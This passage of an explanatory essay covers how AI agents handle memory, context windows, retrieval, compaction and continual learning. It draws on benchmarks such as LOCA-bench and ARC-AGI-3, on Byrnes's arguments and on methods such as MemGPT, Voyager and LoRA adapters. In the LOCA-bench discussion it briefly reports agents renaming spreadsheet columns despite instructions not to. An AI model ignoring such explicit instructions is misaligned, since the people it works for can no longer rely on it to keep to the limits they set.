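A longer window doesn't help much if the model fails to use what is in it. In 2023 people tested this by hiding one odd sentence in a long document and asking the model about it, a test called "needle in a haystack". Later work found that models made the least use of material in the middle of a long input, and that most could effectively use no more than half of their advertised window.

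Newer models are much better at plain recall. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model receives a long conversation in which a user requests many similar pieces of writing, and it must then reproduce a particular one. With eight near-identical requests and inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8% and Astra 96.3%, according to OpenAI's own figures in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

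In *LOCA-bench*, Zeng, Huang and He (2026) designed a test closer to real work, which demands more than recall. They used 15 office tasks, such as collecting the details of every final exam from a course website and a mailbox and entering them in a spreadsheet. The website, mailbox and other services were simulated, so the researchers could vary the amount of material without changing the instructions. An agent would have to read between 8,000 and 256,000 tokens, depending on the size of the task. At each of seven sizes, they ran five versions of every task using the ReAct loop, for 75 runs per size. A script then checked whether the final spreadsheet or database was exactly right.

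| Model | Its window | 8K of material | 32K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200K | 96.0% | 84.0% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 400K | 72.0% | 60.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050K | 64.0% | 40.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 130K | 78.7% | 61.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 260K | 74.7% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.7% |

Some of these declines occurred because runs outgrew the context window and the software dropped the oldest text, which must have hurt Claude and DeepSeek on the larger tasks. This can't explain Gemini's result. With 128,000 tokens of material, Gemini's runs averaged about 101,000 tokens, a tenth of its window, and it still failed almost four times in five.

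In one failed run, an agent had to find all the products in an online shop that met certain conditions. It fetched the first 100, found no match and stopped, although the shop had more than 200. Another agent correctly read a machine's vibration as 1.61 but later wrote it down as 2.46. Others renamed columns despite instructions not to.

The test probably exaggerates the effect of length, because more material also means more work. A person copying out 200 exam dates would make more mistakes than one copying ten, however good their memory. The models tested date from late 2025, and several of the companies have since released much stronger ones.

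To separate length from other kinds of difficulty, Qin and colleagues collected 6,550 questions about documents of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and marked the passages needed to answer each one. They tested four models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Within a given type of task, going from a fairly short document to a fairly long one (the 25th to the 75th percentile) lowered scores by 1.7 percentage points. Needing a larger share of the document lowered them by 2.1 points, and needing more reasoning steps by 1.6. Length lowered scores by 2.0 points when the relevant passages were widely scattered, compared with 1.1 when they were closer together. That difference of about one point is small, though the paper's summary calls it a sharp decline.

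The two results are compatible. In Qin and colleagues' test, the model reads a document once and answers one question, while an agent in *LOCA-bench* has to get dozens of steps right, so a small loss of reliability at each step can make the whole task fail. An agent that gets each of 50 steps right 99% of the time completes all of them 61% of the time. At 97% per step, it completes them all only 22% of the time.

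Exhaustive checking seems especially hard. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, gave models a list of words about 128,000 tokens long and asked them to find a run of consecutive words that met certain conditions. Most models did much worse when asked for all such runs instead of any one, even though the list contained only one, so the correct answer was the same. *General Decision Models* (2026) found that three recent models still had the old weakness with information in the middle of the input, even when inputs were no longer than 16,000 tokens.

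It is therefore a bit generous to compare the context window to a person's working memory, as a commenter did under nostalgebraist's post. Someone halfway through a job remembers what she has concluded, what she has ruled out and what still needs doing. A context window is more like a complete transcript. It contains conclusions only if somebody wrote them down, and the model has to find them again among everything else.

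### Retrieving memories from a store

The alternative to a longer window is to store the text elsewhere and bring back a small part of it. Gao's 2020 agent kept a running summary. In the 2023 paper *Generative Agents*, Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford and Google kept all the text and used software to search it.

They built a simulated town with 25 characters, all controlled by GPT-3.5. The software recorded whatever a character saw, said or did as a dated list of sentences. Before each decision it gave every sentence a score and copied the highest-scoring ones into the context window. The score was

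score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.995 for each hour since the software last retrieved the memory. The model rates importance from 1 to 10 when the software stores the memory. Making a bed gets about 1, and a break-up close to 10. For relevance, another network turns each sentence into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and the software measures how closely this list matches the one for the current situation. The software then rescales all three scores so that the highest among the candidates becomes 1 and the lowest becomes 0.

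Suppose the agent building the dentist's booking system is about to write the code for reserving a slot. It has three memories, and there is room for only one. The raw values here are invented, and the rescaled values are in brackets.

| Memory | Hours ago | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patient may hold two appointments at once | 336 | 0.19 (0) | 8 (1) | 0.80 (1) | 2.00 |
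| The practice has new opening hours | 48 | 0.79 (0.74) | 6 (0.67) | 0.55 (0.5) | 1.91 |
| The test server restarted | 1 | 0.995 (1) | 2 (0) | 0.30 (0) | 1.00 |

The two-week-old remark scores slightly higher than the opening hours, so the agent retrieves it and writes the right code. But suppose the remark had come in the middle of a chatty email and the model had given it an importance of 4. The rescaled importance would then be 0.5 for the remark and 1 for the opening hours, and the totals would be 1.50 and 2.24. The agent would retrieve the opening hours instead and allow the double booking, even though the remark was still in the store.

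Park and colleagues saw much the same thing. One character remembered that he was supposed to discuss the local election at a Valentine's Day party, but he wasn't sure there would be a party. The software had retrieved one memory and missed another he needed to make sense of it. On the whole, the method worked well enough for the town. One character started with the idea of holding the party, the news spread through conversations, and five of the twelve characters she invited turned up. Human judges also found the characters less believable when the researchers removed parts of the memory system.

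Retrieval is weakest when a task depends on many memories. *AgentLongBench* (2026) tested agents on puzzles in which every earlier clue is a necessary premise. Models given the whole history mostly did better than the same models with a retrieval or memory system, because one missing clue breaks the deduction. One memory system had a slight lead at 32,000 tokens but lost it as the history grew. This weakens the case for replacing a long window with retrieval, since agents need retrieval when the history is long.

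### Moving text in and out of the window

In *Generative Agents* the software decides what to bring back, using the same formula every time. Charles Packer and colleagues at Berkeley gave that job to the model in *MemGPT*, also from 2023. They borrowed the idea from operating systems, which let a computer work with more data than its fast memory can hold by moving pages of data to and from a disk. It works like this:

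1. The context window holds fixed instructions, a short block of key facts that the model can edit, and the most recent messages.
2. When the window is about 70% full, the software inserts a warning. The model can then copy anything important into the block of facts or into an archive.
3. When the window is full, the software removes the oldest messages and puts a summary in their place. The originals go into a database.
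4. At any time the model can issue a command to search the database or the archive. The results come back a page at a time, and the model can keep searching before it replies to the user.

Packer and colleagues tested this with questions about earlier conversations. GPT-4 answered 32.1% correctly when it had only a summary of those conversations, and 92.5% with MemGPT. The weights were the same in both cases, so a frozen network could use text that had left its window long before, which refutes the narrow doubt in its literal form.

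The questions in that test implied that there was something to look up, but the booking code doesn't. An agent with no trace of the dentist's rule in its window has no particular reason to search for rules about double appointments, unless it habitually checks the client's requirements before writing anything. MemGPT's editable block of facts helps because it is always in view, but it is small, and the model has to recognise in week one that the remark belongs there.

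### Notes and summaries in current agents

The agents of 2025 and 2026 combine simpler forms of these ideas. Many write notes to ordinary files. When the context window is nearly full, the scaffold may also have the model summarise the history and continue from the summary, which developers call compaction, or it may delete long outputs from old commands.

Zeng and colleagues compared several such methods on their office tasks with 128,000 tokens of material. The percentages are the share of 75 runs in which the task was completed.

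| Method | What the agent can lose | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The oldest text, if the run outgrows the window | 38.7% | 21.3% | 10.7% |
| Delete old command results | Facts it read but did not write down | 40.0% | 24.0% | 12.0% |
| Delete old reasoning | Its reasons for earlier decisions | 37.3% | 28.0% | 12.0% |
| Compaction | Details missing from the summary | 36.0% | 24.0% | 13.3% |
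| Memory files | Anything it did not save or does not reopen | 44.0% | 30.7% | 8.0% |
| Write code that calls the tools | Whatever the code filters out | 49.3% | 30.7% | 24.0% |

Most of these differences amount to a handful of runs and could be chance. The clearest gains came from a method that hardly looks like memory, in which the model writes a short program to do the searching. For example, the program goes through every page of the shop's catalogue, without stopping after the first 100 products, and returns only the matching ones. This keeps hundreds of irrelevant products out of the context window.

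Memory files helped the two stronger models but not DeepSeek, which fits the pattern in the previous section, where scaffolds helped only when the model could use them. Compaction did little for GPT-5.2 or Gemini, but this was a weak test because the software summarised only after 200,000 tokens, and the average run of either model was already shorter than that.

A scaffold can also save space by handing parts of the work to fresh copies of the model, each with its own window. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse this way, completing 26.7% of the tasks in Anthropic's agent scaffold, compared with 34.0% without it. On some tasks it launched many copies without giving them the tools they needed, then had to start again with much of its own window used up.

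Compaction also loses more detail over long jobs, because each new summary is partly a summary of the last one. If a detail has a 90% chance of surviving each round, it has only a 35% chance of surviving ten. OpenAI acknowledged the problem when it launched Astra, and gave the example of a summary that omits why an attempted repair didn't work. For its programming tool Codex, it introduced an experimental feature that lets Astra keep notes from one window to the next and search the full text of earlier windows, including messages and test results that the notes left out. This is close to MemGPT's design, and it appeared in a leading company's product about three years after the research paper. The feature was still optional at launch.

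### The two ARC-AGI-3 scores

The most striking evidence that this machinery matters comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. The games come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the aim by trying things. People can solve all of them. Players are scored on how many actions they need compared with humans, so forgetting an early discovery lowers the score.

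In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why its model GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly at the games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the low scores to two features of ARC Prize's harness, or scaffold. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, the text it writes for itself before answering, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the thinking behind them. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

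OpenAI had an interest in this result, but in September ARC Prize ran a similar comparison itself and published both scores for Astra on the day the model launched. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, on games that are not public. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

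Those two headline scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons, so the full set of results gives a better comparison.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At equal settings, the gap is 36 to 81 points. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every setting. On the games Astra solved both ways, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter, presumably because the model didn't have to work out the same things again.

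The whole gap can't simply be attributed to memory, because the Provider Adapter changes at least two things at once. In July OpenAI had made the two changes one after the other and reported that each helped, but it published no separate scores, and ARC Prize's results cover only the combination. The last row of the table shows a gain of more than 60 points with reasoning set to "none". If the model really did no private reasoning at that setting, there was none to preserve, and the gain must have come from something else, such as the way the harness kept the conversation. But OpenAI's page for developers doesn't list "none" among Astra's reasoning settings, so it isn't clear what the model did there.

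OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained and long conversations compacted, so the Standard harness puts Astra in a situation it wasn't trained for. Some of its lower score there may reflect this unfamiliarity more than a lack of information. The preserved reasoning is also hidden from ARC Prize, so outsiders can't check what it contains. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize reports a single run for each setting, so "none" may beat "low" in the Standard harness partly by luck. But luck of that size can't explain a gap between the harnesses that appears in all six rows.

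The model matters at least as much as the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness. So a better model added 55 points under the same memory restrictions, and better context management then added up to 37 more.

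Astra did better partly because it took better notes. According to ARC Prize, it invented a compact shorthand for each game, writing a sequence of moves as, for example, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". Other models had done something similar, but less precisely. As with the agents of 2023, the models had space for notes before they were good enough to use it well.

ARC Prize cautions that the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most work. A player can learn early which facts will matter, because the same mechanisms return on later levels. The dentist's remark is harder to recognise as worth keeping. In either harness, what Astra learns about a game exists only as text or saved reasoning from that run, and its weights do not change.

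## Learning permanently from experience

An agent with good notes can look up the dentist's rule about double appointments a month after hearing it. The human contractor remembers the rule too, but by then she has also got better at the job and may have found a new way of thinking about the practice's odd schedule. Continual learning is this kind of lasting change in what a system knows or can do as a result of its experience. Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that most current AI systems do not have it built in.

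The stronger doubt about memory is that a network with fixed weights could store any number of new facts in its notes and still be unable to learn a new concept or skill.

### Byrnes's argument in 2020

In the summer of 2020, Steven Byrnes made an early case for this doubt in *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* (Byrnes, 2020). He argued that scaling up a transformer like GPT-3 might never produce general intelligence. A transformer is a network built as a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one below. Byrnes described his confidence as very low and wrote that he had almost deleted the post. In 2023 he added a note telling readers not to assume that he still agreed with all or even most of it.

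Byrnes began with the idea that any network design does some kinds of calculation well and others extremely inefficiently. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, looks ahead through possible moves because engineers wrote that search by hand. Byrnes guessed that a generic network that had to learn the search might run it a million times less efficiently. If general intelligence depends on a calculation that transformers do badly, more computing power may not help much.

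The calculation Byrnes had in mind was a search through generative models, which are small simulations of what one would observe if something were true. Someone who hears "I have a banana blanket" considers a blanket printed with bananas, or perhaps one made of peels, and settles on the interpretation that best fits her other beliefs. Byrnes thought that the human brain is built to do this and that GPT-3 had learned to approximate it within the range of its training data. He suspected that the approximation fell short in two important ways.

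Byrnes distinguished between a network's weights and its activations, the temporary numbers it computes afresh for each text. He had little doubt that GPT-3's activations could change quickly and flexibly in response to a thought-provoking passage, but its weights change slowly and over many examples. His example was "Quantum Capacitance", a concept from physics. A person who knows some physics can read a couple of descriptions, connect them to what she already understands, and then use and build on the concept for years. A future GPT could also learn to use it properly from many texts that mention it. But Byrnes was sceptical that one good explanation in the training data would be enough, and more sceptical still that the model could invent the concept. He thought activations alone could take it only a couple of steps of inference beyond the concepts that people frequently use in its training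 data.

The other shortfall came from the number of layers, which is 96 in GPT-3. Byrnes wrote that if a transformer imitates roughly the first 100 milliseconds of the brain's search, "that's all you can ever get". A person, by contrast, can stare at a faulty line of code for another minute and then see the problem.

He gave little weight to GPT-3's lack of a body, vision or a reward signal, because OpenAI could add those later. In the comments he accepted that attaching a separate memory or a tree search might fill the gaps. So he was defending the doubt as a claim about architecture, but only about the transformer on its own.

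The weakest step in the argument is the one from how people think to what any general intelligence needs. One commenter saw no real case for that step, and Byrnes had conceded in the post that he might be anthropomorphizing. But the claim about new concepts doesn't depend on the theory of the brain, and he has kept defending a version of it.

### Written reasoning and the layer limit

The limit on layers applies to the work a network does for one token, so a model with L layers that writes T tokens of reasoning can take up to

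L × T

steps in sequence. For GPT-3, 1,000 tokens of reasoning would allow 96,000. One of the first commenters had already seen GPT-3 answer some questions correctly only after a prompt encouraged it to talk the problem through.

Byrnes agreed that this helped to some extent. But he thought the network might barely manage to form an idea and write it down, then need perhaps 30 layers at the next token just to understand its note, leaving too few layers to build on it. He estimated that a new gadget might take 500 insights, many of which depend on earlier ones, so the model would have to store its insights in its weights before it could go far. Another commenter asked why the remaining 66 layers weren't enough, and whether human working memory has the same problem. Byrnes accepted that more layers would allow more steps, but still expected a limit somewhere.

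Companies now train models to write long private reasoning. Even with the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra did far better on the ARC-AGI-3 games at its highest reasoning setting than at its low one. A model with a fixed number of layers can therefore do better by thinking for longer, and the 100-millisecond ceiling doesn't apply to models as people now use them.

The point about rereading is harder to dismiss. Within a transformer, information moves only upward through the layers. A conclusion that forms in the top layer can reach the bottom layer of the next pass only as a token. One token from GPT-3's vocabulary of about 50,000 carries at most 16 bits, while the internal state behind it consists of 12,288 numbers. A model can preserve more of that state by writing a longer explanation, but it must then interpret the text from the bottom layer up every time.

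### Why companies keep the weights fixed

The obvious remedy is to let the weights change while the model works. The trouble is that each weight contributes to many abilities at once. A network with only two weights is enough to show this:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose the network has learned to answer 2 when both inputs are 1, and both of its weights are 1. A new experience shows that it should answer 3 when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0. It answers 1, so training raises w₁. Training doesn't change w₂, because w₂ has no effect on the error when x₂ is 0. Once w₁ reaches 3, the network gets the new case right, but it now answers 4 instead of 2 when both inputs are 1.

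Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Weights of 3 and −1 would give the right answer to both cases, so a shortage of room isn't the cause. Training on the new case alone doesn't find those weights, but alternating between the two cases would. A company can therefore prevent some forgetting by mixing old material into every new lesson, but this makes small lessons expensive. The company also has to choose old material that protects everything the model can do, and GPT-3 learned its abilities from 300 billion tokens.

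Deciding what to learn is also a problem. In ordinary training, every position in a text comes with a correct next token, but a month at the dental practice leaves a log of commands, errors and remarks with nothing to mark which decisions were good. An agent that trained on the whole log might learn to repeat its own mistakes. Customers could also teach it false or dangerous things, and a company would need to repeat its pre-release tests after every change to the model.

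Storing and running a separate model for each dental practice would also be far more expensive than sharing one. At two bytes per weight, a copy of GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes. If the weights are fixed, one copy can serve every customer, and the dentist's notes might add a few hundred kilobytes.

Companies also update the weights when they train and release a new version. A commenter under Byrnes's *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) suggested that a whole line of models in a sense learns this way, because user feedback about one model's bad behaviour influences the training of the next. That may be true of the product, but it helps the dental practice little, because the agent would have to wait for the next release, and its training probably won't cover the quirks of one dentist's schedule.

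### Skills stored as programs

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, found a way for an agent to accumulate skills without touching GPT-4's weights. Their agent plays Minecraft, a game with no fixed ending in which players gather materials and make better and better tools, from wood through stone and iron to diamond. It works like this:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the player's possessions and surroundings, along with a list of past successes and failures. It proposes a new task that shouldn't be too hard.
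2. Software searches a library of stored programs and puts the five most relevant ones in the prompt.
3. GPT-4 writes a program for the task and the game runs it. Any errors, or messages such as one about two missing planks, go back to GPT-4 for another attempt.
4. A second instance of GPT-4 judges whether the task succeeded. If it did, the software adds the program to the library. If the agent is still stuck after four rounds, it moves on to something else.

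New programs can use old ones, so the skills build on each other. Within 160 rounds of prompting, the agent found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other agents in the comparison.

Wang and colleagues then emptied the player's inventory, started a new world and set four tasks the agent had not done before. Each agent had three attempts at each task and up to 50 rounds per attempt. The table gives the average number of rounds in successful attempts, with the number of successes in brackets.

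| Agent | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | (0 of 3) | (0 of 3) | (0 of 3) | (0 of 3) |
| AutoGPT | (0 of 3) | (0 of 3) | (0 of 3) | (0 of 3) |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 39 (1 of 3) | 30 (1 of 3) | (0 of 3) | 30 (2 of 3) |
| Voyager without its library | 36 (2 of 3) | 30 (3 of 3) | 27 (3 of 3) | 26 (3 of 3) |
| Voyager | 19 (3 of 3) | 18 (3 of 3) | 21 (3 of 3) | 18 (3 of 3) |

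The library reduced the number of rounds Voyager needed by between 22% and 47%. Voyager could usually do the tasks without it, so much of its advantage over AutoGPT came from other parts, such as the checking of results. The AutoGPT rows are more interesting as evidence of learning, because AutoGPT failed all 12 attempts on its own but succeeded in 4 of 12 with Voyager's programs. There were too few attempts for the exact numbers to mean much, but the library evidently held what Voyager had learned, and another agent could use it more easily than people can pass on their skills.

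This learning lasts and improves performance, so it is more than retrieving facts. Some of the contractor's progress at the dental practice is similar, for example if she writes a script that puts new code on its unreliable server and reuses it every week. But GPT-4 probably knew a great deal about Minecraft from its training data. It didn't have to form the concept of a pickaxe or a furnace, only to work out reliable procedures for using them. This example therefore doesn't answer Byrnes's doubt about new concepts.

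### Small additions to the weights

A cheaper way to change a network is to leave its original weights alone and train a small addition to them, called a LoRA adapter. Suppose W is one of the network's tables of weights, with d rows and d columns. The adapted network uses

W′ = W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and d columns, and r is small. Training changes only A and B, so it adjusts 2dr numbers in place of d². With GPT-3's d of 12,288 and an r of 8, that is about 197,000 numbers instead of 151 million, or 768 times fewer.

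Each dental practice could then have its own adapter on top of a shared model. If an adapter caused harm, the company could remove it and restore the original model exactly. But while an adapter is in place, it can interfere with the model's old abilities, because its output mixes with that of the original weights.

Making an adapter normally requires a training run. Doc-to-LoRA, which the company Sakana AI presented in February 2026, instead uses a second network, called a hypernetwork, that is trained to predict the adapter a long training run would have produced. Once trained, the hypernetwork can produce an adapter from a document almost immediately. A commenter on Byrnes's 2026 post considered the method one of several very promising recent results. The commenter argued that it filled a gap, because models already learned well from their context but nobody had known an efficient way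 to move that learning into the weights.

For the booking system, such an adapter might help where retrieval failed, because a rule about double appointments stored in the weights could influence the code without any search. But the hypernetwork would first have to capture that one remark from among all the emails, and checking for the rule would be harder in an adapter than in a file of notes.

Another recent approach, end-to-end test-time training, keeps making small adjustments to a model's weights while it reads, using the incoming text as training material. Developers choose the starting weights by training the network to learn from new text, so that these adjustments will be useful.

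Both methods weaken the claim that a language model's weights have to stay fixed in use, but it is less clear that they provide what the contractor has. Absorbing a document adds to a model's knowledge, but somebody still has to decide what from a month's work should become permanent, and the agent needs to keep learning for years without degrading what it had already learned. Byrnes did not count Doc-to-LoRA as what he calls "real" continual learning. Another reader asked whether much larger adapters, with as many numbers as the model has weights, might qualify. An adapter's size does limit how much it can change the model, but a larger one would also take more computation and could interfere with more of the model's old abilities.

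### A score of zero for long-term storage

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to measure how far AI systems are from general intelligence. They divided general intelligence into ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score, based on a theory of human intelligence that psychologists use to design tests. A score of 100% would mean a system matches a well-educated adult. One of the ten abilities is long-term memory storage, the ability to take in and keep new information from recent experience.

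| Model | Working memory (out of 10%) | Long-term storage (out of 10%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2% | 0% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | 4% | 0% | 57% |

Both models scored zero on every part of long-term storage. In the sample questions, the system has to recall the ending of a novel draft the user shared the day before, recall a grocery list, or format a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week. Hendrycks and colleagues called this lack of long-term storage perhaps the most significant bottleneck on the way to AGI and compared it to amnesia.

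They used the term "capability contortions" for long context windows and document search, which people use to compensate for a model's inability to learn permanently. They argued that long contexts are inefficient and fail to scale to tasks with days or weeks of accumulated material. They suggested something like a LoRA adapter that keeps changing with experience as a real solution.

The score of zero is a little misleading as a measure of what agents can do. An agent with a notes file could presumably produce the grocery list, so whether it has long-term storage depends on whether the examiner counts the file as part of the agent. The balance sheet is a better test because the system has to apply what it learned without being reminded. Even that falls some way short of learning new concepts, which was Byrnes's concern.

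Others have objected to how the scores are combined. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, pointed out that a system with 90% on processing speed and nothing on storage would still get nine points towards AGI, and doubted that a system unable to retain anything between sessions could be called generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) combines the same scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies values together, so a single low score greatly reduces the result. Scores of 100 and 0 have an ordinary average of 50 but a geometric mean of 0. Neither objection affects the zero for storage, which was given to two models from 2023 and 2025.

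### Patel and Sutton on learning at work

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought the problem to a wider audience in June 2025 with his essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025), in which he called continual learning a huge bottleneck. He said he had probably spent over a hundred hours trying to build small tools for his podcast with language models, and had found it hard to get normal, humanlike labour out of them. He thought this difficulty, more than stodgy management, explained why large companies had not rebuilt their work around the technology.

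In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he turns this into a dilemma. AI companies were spending heavily to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel, whereas people don't need to rehearse every piece of software they might use. He argues that this effort is pointless if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't.

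The dilemma seems too simple, because a company has to teach a model Excel only once and can then sell the skill to millions of customers. The training could therefore pay off even if models start learning on the job two years later. Patel is right that such training can't cover what is particular to one workplace. He also expected progress to be gradual, predicting on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the companies would probably release something they call continual learning within the next year, and that reaching the human level might take another 5 to 10 years.

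Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, went further in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), saying that continual learning has to happen during a system's normal interaction with the world. The system predicts what will happen, sees what does happen, and changes when it was wrong. Language models learn beforehand from examples of what people said, and in his view they don't change when something unexpected happens. Patel replied that a model working on a maths problem often notices that its approach is wrong and starts again. He also asked why a language model couldn't be the starting point for learning from experience. Sutton answered that starting from human knowledge need not be bad in principle, but that in practice researchers who did so became attached to it, and their methods lost out to ones that learn for themselves.

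Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two defend what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, partly because it contains so many other agents. An agent's knowledge is therefore a rough approximation, they argue, and the agent has to keep adjusting it to the part of the world it is in. When an interviewer mentioned that chatbots already store memories about their users, Sutton answered that "their weights never change".

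The big world hypothesis is a good reason to think that an agent has to keep learning. No training set could have included this dentist's schedule, for example. But the hypothesis doesn't establish that the learning must happen in the weights, and Sutton's claim that models don't change in response to events is true only of the weights. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, for example, Astra worked out unfamiliar rules from the results of its own moves and then acted on them.

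Sutton and Javed believe that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with ideas from the continual backpropagation algorithm, which keeps resetting a small share of the network's least useful units to random values so that the network doesn't lose its ability to learn. The network in the two-weight example had a different kind of instability: it learned the new case easily but lost the old one. The claim that forgetting can be cured at the scale of a large language model would need separate evidence.

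Some who disagree with Patel and Sutton think the model itself doesn't have to be the learner. One reply, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, is that continual learning can be a property of a whole system. Storing what an agent has learned in files also has practical advantages. A company can inspect the files, delete them or load them into a newer model, and confidential material never enters weights that other customers use. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz was less sceptical than Patel about many of the points Patel raised, and remarked that once he has worked out how to make an AI do something, it's done. This is much like Voyager's library, except that a person adds the skills.

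### Byrnes's linear algebra test

In 2026 Byrnes returned to the question, partly in response to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had suggested that longer context windows might be enough. Byrnes called his point narrow and warned readers not to conclude that language models are stupid or can't lead to superintelligence. He thought people had reduced continual learning to keeping track of information. His own example of it was AlphaZero, which started from random weights and became an expert by playing, with each improvement building on earlier ones. He argued that no set of notes could let a 15-year-old do the work of a world expert without the 20 years in between.

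Byrnes proposed a test in which researchers would train a language model on data stripped of linear algebra and everything that depends on it. They would then put several linear algebra textbooks in its context window, let it write out reasoning at any length, and see whether it could solve hard problems that go beyond the books. He predicted that it would fail, though he noted that nobody had run the test.

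His reason develops the layer argument from 2020. A textbook sentence about eigenvectors makes sense only to someone who understands matrices, which in turn requires other concepts. A student changes as she studies, so after some weeks the sentence is easy. The model's weights don't change, so at every token it has to process the textbook from scratch, with only one pass through its layers to make sense of it. Any notes it writes are more text that it has to process in the same way.

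A commenter answered that the notes could be better than the textbook. The model could translate a new idea into terms it already understands, for example by describing a matrix as a way of moving every point in space. The early layers could then process that description quickly at each later token, leaving the upper layers free for other computation. Reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations that suit it, and to try another when one doesn't help.

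How far this works depends on whether new concepts have short translations. Suppose that each concept in a book needs two from the level below to define it. Spelling out a concept ten levels up in ordinary words then takes

2¹⁰ = 1,024

pieces, and every further level doubles the number. A good analogy can replace most of them, but it usually leaves out details that matter for hard problems. So the commenter's method probably works for a few levels and gets worse as they accumulate, unless the model finds better analogies at each stage. This fits Byrnes's original claim that a transformer can get only a short distance from familiar concepts, although the distance may be a good deal longer than the couple of steps he allowed in 2020.

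Some experiments address the related question of whether a network with fixed weights can imitate another system's learning. Byrnes accepted a 2022 result suggesting that learning from context can reproduce a small number of weight updates, but doubted that it could reproduce millions. A commenter pointed to *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*, in which a network watches another program learn to play and then seems to improve faster than that program did. Byrnes objected that the network may simply have seen good play later in the training data. Someone who watches a friend beat a video game after 20 tries can do it in two, but has learned the game rather than how to learn. The commenter conceded the point for that result but maintained, less confidently, that the network's performance on unfamiliar tasks was different. Byrnes suggested cutting off the training data before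 the program gets good and checking whether the network surpasses anything it saw.

He expects someone will eventually invent real continual learning, in which an algorithm changes the weights as the system runs. People disagree about how hard that is. One reader of Astral Codex Ten suspected that economics was a bigger obstacle than any technical limit, because companies would have more reason to pursue continual learning if their current methods stopped producing gains. Another replied that companies were surely already trying every available approach.

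Byrnes's stricter standard also makes his doubt less relevant to most long jobs. When a reader pointed out that models could already do programming tasks that take people eight hours, he answered that this involved no learning in his sense, since a person who had read two billion lines of code, about a century of reading day and night, could do such tasks by combining things she already knew. The same could well be true of a month's work on a booking system. His opponent in the linear algebra exchange thought that even AI research might need few deeply new concepts, because existing ones can still yield so many improvements. If so, a model with fixed weights could do most of this work if it kept good notes and kept working toward its goal. It would fall behind people mainly where the work requires ideas that nobody has written down.

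## Whether a text predictor can have lasting goals

A notes file can keep the line "build the booking system" indefinitely, but that only helps if the agent keeps acting on it. People had little reason to expect this of GPT-3, which could easily respond to an angry email in its prompt by writing more angry email instead of code. The doubt about goals is also harder to test than the doubt about memory, partly because people use the word "goal" for at least four different things.

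| Meaning | Example | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Give a high probability to the token that really comes next | Until training ends |
| Prompted goal | An instruction to build the booking system | While the instruction is in the window and the model acts on it |
| Trained disposition | A tendency to help whoever is asking | Until someone retrains the model |
| Goal across situations | Making money, whether the job is a booking system or a poem | From one job to the next, whatever the instructions |

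The early doubters accepted that GPT-3 had a training objective and that a user could write a goal into its prompt, but they doubted it would keep to that goal for long. According to nostalgebraist, it lacked any goal that carried over between situations.

It is hard to say whether trained dispositions count as lasting goals. GPT-3 had few of them in 2020 beyond continuing text, while later models have many. But a disposition isn't necessarily a goal. A helpful model will work for a dentist on Monday and a rival practice on Tuesday, and be equally helpful to both without having a lasting aim for either business.

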